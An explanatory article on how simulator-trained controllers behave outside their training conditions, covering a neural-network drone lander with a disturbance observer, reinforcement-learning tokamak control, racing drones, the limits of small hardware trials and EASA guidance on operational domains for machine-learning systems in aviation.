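A simulator never matches a machine exactly, so every hardware trial takes a learned controller at least slightly outside its training conditions. Some engineers accept this and add conventional feedback to correct the network's mistakes, as in recent trials of a drone landing beside a slope. Others train and operate the controller so that it stays where its simulator is reliable, as in a fusion experiment in Switzerland.

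### A landing pad beside a slope

Close to the ground, air from a drone's own rotors pushes it upwards, and this ground effect can keep it from touching down. *Neural Lander* (2018) trained a network to predict the extra force and subtracted the prediction from the force that the rotors should produce. The prediction depends on the rotor command, which depends on the prediction, so the controller finds both by repeated substitution. This converges if any change in the command changes the predicted force by a smaller amount, which a low enough Lipschitz constant guarantees.

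Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) keep such a network in *Neural-ESO* but also measure its error during flight. Their drone uses an extended state observer (ESO), a standard control-engineering tool that estimates an unknown disturbance from its effect on the drone's motion. They compared four controllers. The first, plain PD (proportional-derivative) control, computes a command from the errors in position and speed and ignores ground effect. The other three also subtract an estimate of the disturbance, which comes from the network alone, the observer alone, or both.

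The network's inputs are altitude, vertical speed, the previous thrust and two tilt angles. To collect training data, the team landed the drone on flat ground with the observer alone and used the observer's estimates as the correct answers.

### The corrective pathway

Let $f$ be the true disturbance, expressed as an acceleration, and $f_N$ the network's prediction. The observer continually predicts the drone's position $\hat x$ and compares it with the measured position $x$. It then adjusts a correction $\Delta\hat f$:

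$$\hat f=f_N+\Delta\hat f,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\Delta\hat f=\beta_3\,(x-\hat x),$$

where $\beta_3$ is a fixed gain. If the drone is higher than predicted, the upward push must be stronger than $\hat f$, and the correction grows until prediction and measurement agree. The controller subtracts $\hat f$ from the commanded acceleration, so the tracking error $e$ obeys

$$\ddot e+k_d\dot e+k_p e=\hat f-f .$$

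In a made-up example, the ground pushes the drone with 1 m/s² and $k_p=10$. With no estimate of this push, the drone settles 10 cm from its target. If the network was trained on flat ground and predicts only 0.6 m/s², the drone settles 4 cm away. With the observer running, the correction rises to 0.4 m/s² and the offset disappears.

But the correction takes time. Zhang, Suganda and colleagues set the observer's gains with a single number, its bandwidth $\omega_o$. Solving their error equations for a network error that keeps changing at a rate $r$ gives a lag of $3r/\omega_o$ in the estimate. A constant error therefore does no lasting harm, but one that changes quickly can't be fully corrected in time. The Lipschitz constant $L_N$ matters because the network's output can change at most $L_N$ times as fast as its inputs.

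The paper proves that the errors eventually stay within a fixed band if the feedback gains are high enough for the chosen $L_N$. The proof also assumes limits on how fast the true disturbance and the commands can change. It does not give the band's width in centimetres for this drone, so the practical evidence comes from the flights.

### Errors in three settings

The table gives mean altitude errors in centimetres, with standard deviations, over five trials. The landing columns show the error after the drone settled. The last column shows the root-mean-square error during fast figure-of-eight flights near the ground.

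| Controller | Normal landing | Beside a slope | Fast flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 10.95 ± 0.57 | not reported | 4.08 ± 1.03 |
| PD and network | 2.49 ± 0.15 | 3.74 ± 1.88 | 5.47 ± 0.56 |
| PD and observer | 1.84 ± 1.89 | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 1.91 ± 0.83 |
| Neural-ESO (both) | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 1.53 ± 2.07 | 4.09 ± 0.21 |
| Neural-ESO, retrained | not tested | not tested | 0.89 ± 0.52 |

The network combined with an observer was the most accurate in the setting where the network had trained. Beside the slope, its average error was four times as large, though still less than half that of the network without an observer. The observer alone had the lowest average error beside the slope, so adding the network made the landing less accurate on average.

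That average may depend on a single landing. Four errors of 0.6 cm and one of 5.2 cm would give almost exactly the mean and standard deviation that the paper reports for Neural-ESO beside the slope, and four errors of 1 cm and one of 5.2 cm would match the observer's result in the normal zone. A few more flights could therefore change how these two controllers rank.

The slope mainly changed the dynamics. None of the network's five inputs describes the terrain, so at a given altitude, speed, thrust and tilt, the network makes the same prediction with or without a slope. A distance-based detector could therefore miss the problem. The observer's correction might serve as an alarm instead, much like a prediction-error score, although the study did not test this.

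The fast flights were harder for the network, and without the observer it did worse than plain PD control. Zhang, Suganda and colleagues write that Neural-ESO still outperformed PD, but the errors were 4.09 and 4.08 cm. A different design, which replaces the observer with a network and so has no separate correction, could not complete the path.

The team then retrained the network on 30 seconds of flight along the figure of eight, using the total estimate $\hat f$ as the training target. This cut the error to less than half that of the observer alone. The correction's most useful contribution here was probably to keep the drone flying well enough to collect the data. But the retrained network was tested on the same path it had trained on, so its success came from a larger training region, not from extrapolation.

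*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports a similar reversal in simulation. Adding the Neural Lander network to a conventional controller cut the landing error from 2.20 to 0.57 metres but raised the take-off error from 0.13 to 0.24 metres.

### A lower Lipschitz constant

The Neural-ESO network takes standardised inputs and was fitted to standardised outputs. With $L_N=1$, moving the inputs by one standard deviation can therefore move the output by at most one standard deviation. Zhang, Suganda and colleagues compared four limits:

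| Limit $L_N$ | Normal landing (cm) | Beside the slope (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 ± 2.42 | 1.69 ± 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 1.53 ± 2.07 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 ± 2.11 | 2.59 ± 2.49 |

Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.5 cut the average error beside the slope by more than half but nearly doubled it in the normal zone. With the lower limit, the network cannot follow the ground effect as closely where its training data are good, but its output also swings less where the data are poor. The team chose 1 because they prioritized accuracy in normal landings.

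The loss of accuracy is better established than the gain in robustness. If each row comes from five independent landings, the difference is nearly five times its standard error in the normal zone but about equal to it beside the slope. On the slope at 0.5, Neural-ESO also beat the observer alone by only 0.3 millimetres, much less than the variation between flights.

The row for 0.2 is harder to explain. A network with a Lipschitz constant of zero outputs a constant, which the observer cancels. Very low limits should therefore bring the errors close to those of the observer alone, 1.84 and 0.66 cm. The measured errors were higher in both settings, though chance may account for much of that. The row also contradicts the paper's statement that every limit below 2 beat the network without an observer. In the normal zone, the error was 2.73 cm with a limit of 0.2 and 2.49 cm for the network without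 an observer.

### Training a tokamak controller to avoid bad regions

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that holds a hot plasma with magnetic fields, with the aim of producing fusion energy. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained networks to control the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center. Each network reads magnetic measurements and coil currents 10,000 times a second and sets the voltages of 19 coils. The team trained each network entirely in a simulator and did not adjust it on the machine.

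The simulator is generally accurate, but it represents some plasma states poorly. If those states earned a high reward in simulation, a controller could learn to use them and then fail on the machine. Degrave and colleagues prevented this with a method they call "learned-region avoidance". When the simulated plasma met a specified condition, the episode ended and the controller received a large negative reward. They used the same rule to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum coil current.

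Ending an episode early reduces the total reward even without the penalty. The team scaled the reward so that one second of perfect control earned 100. A controller that triggered a stop after 0.4 seconds could therefore have earned at most 40 before it received the penalty, and it earned nothing for the rest of the run. Over many episodes, training favours controllers that keep away from the limits.

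Ending every training episode at a limit differs from DAgger, which collects examples of recovery from a learner's mistakes. Training then contains no examples from beyond the limit, so the controller can only extrapolate there. The method therefore depends on the real plasma staying inside the limits too.

Several other choices made that more likely. A conventional controller first created the plasma, then handed it over at a preset time. Training episodes started at that same point, from equilibrium states the team had reconstructed from earlier experiments. In each episode, the team also varied the plasma's electrical resistance and the parameters that describe its pressure and current profile, within ranges based on machine data. The network did not receive these values, so it had to work across the whole range. The network's first layer normalises its outputs and passes them through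 tanh, which keeps extreme readings from producing unlimited commands.

The team also used penalties to avoid a hardware fault. The power supply could stick at zero current when the current in a coil changed direction and the requested voltage was too low. A penalty on currents near zero taught the controller to request higher voltages as the current crossed zero, which prevented the sticking.

In a test of the basic tasks, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape, against goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Another controller held a tall, narrow plasma whose vertical instability had a growth rate above 1.4 kHz. If this rate is exponential and per second, a deviation grows by about 15% between one command and the next. Other controllers produced plasma shapes proposed for future reactors and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

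These results show that a controller trained in a simulator can work on a real system that is fast and unstable. They do not measure how much the avoidance rules contributed, since the controllers also benefited from varied plasma parameters and models of sensor noise and delay. Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which control of the plasma is lost. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a protective layer such as a simpler fallback controller.

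Later work has improved both the controller and the available simulators. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey et al., 2023) reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and describes tests of the improved controllers on TCV. The original simulator did not model how heat and current move through the plasma. Google DeepMind released the code for TORAX, a simulator that does, in May 2024, according to the company's web article *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022, later updated). A better simulator could shrink the regions that a controller has to avoid.

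### Racing drones

A racing drone always flies near the limits of its motors, where simulator errors matter most. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), a policy trained in simulation for ten minutes set faster lap times than three human champions in time trials in June 2022, and its times varied less from lap to lap. However, an external motion-capture system gave it a nearly perfect reading of its state, and it reacted faster than the pilots.

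*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that relied on its own camera and motion sensors and raced head-to-head against opponents. The team first flew Swift on the real track and measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation. They then added those differences to the simulator and continued training there, which brought the training region closer to race conditions.

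Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions and set the fastest time by half a second. The number of wins is weaker evidence than the time, because Swift would win at least 15 of 25 races against equally good opponents about 21% of the time. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent and four followed a collision with a gate. In the other two, Swift was slower.

A human pilot whose drone still works after a crash can often recover and finish the race. Swift was not trained to recover from crashes. A tumbling drone with undamaged rotors may still be in the recoverable set, so it can fail to continue because of what the controller learned rather than because of the drone's physical limits.

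*MonoRace* (2026) describes a drone that won a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi, outside the laboratory, against other autonomous drones and three human champions. It flew with a single camera and no external motion tracking. The race was a harder test of perception than the 2022 time trials, but it did not test extrapolation systematically, because it ranked the competitors on one course without varying the starting states or the faults one at a time.

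### What a few trials can settle

After five landings without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A team would need 299 landings in a row without a crash to bring that limit below 1%, and even then the result would apply only to conditions like those tested. The drone study used five trials per setting and one arrangement of the slope, so it cannot show how the error depends on the slope's angle or distance.

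Hardware trials are also a selected sample. A crash or a plasma disruption can damage the machine, so engineers seldom test a controller that did badly in simulation, and they rarely start a trial in a state from which they expect failure. Degrave and colleagues report the accuracy of individual experiments but not a success rate over all attempts. Such results can show that a controller is capable of a task, but not how often it fails or where its region of attraction ends.

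Trials also often change several conditions at once. The fast drone flights differed from the landings in speed and path, and the team also flew higher for safety. Extra height normally weakens ground effect, while speed can make the airflow more turbulent. A slow figure of eight at the same height would have helped to separate the effects of height and speed. That would be one more run in a simulator, but on a real machine each extra condition takes time and risks damage.

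### Declared operating domains in aviation

An aircraft maker cannot test-fly every combination of conditions before approval, so regulators want a statement of where a learned function is meant to work. In its 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks the developer to define an *operational domain* for the whole system, meaning the conditions under which it is designed to function as intended. A more detailed *operational design domain* covers the part that contains the learned model, and guides the selection of training data and the monitoring of the model's inputs in service.

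For a drone like the one that landed beside a slope, the operational domain could specify flat ground, while the network's design domain would list ranges of altitude, speed, thrust and tilt. A monitor that checked only those inputs could find them all in range beside a slope, so the drone would need a map or another sensor to detect that it had left its operational domain. Separate ranges also allow combinations that were never tested. For example, a drone may have trained with heavy loads and in strong winds, but never with both at once.

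In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes assurance as evidence that a system performs safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants where that domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and how they will detect changes in the data and falling performance after deployment. But Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives limited guidance on defining the two domains and tracing them through to the network.

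The 2024 guidance covers models that stay fixed after approval, and it excludes reinforcement learning. It is also limited to systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It would therefore not cover controllers like the racing and tokamak ones, even if they were built for aircraft. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new version that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present, and accepted comments on it until August 12.

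These documents are guidance, and general binding rules are still in preparation. EASA already applies its first two concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. Its rulemaking builds on the 2024 guidance, according to its terms of reference. The agency published the first proposal in November 2025, which contains general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people.

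Comments on that proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 10 EASA had not published its responses, and that a second proposal to adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation was still to come. The proposal also responds to the EU's AI Act, which will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).
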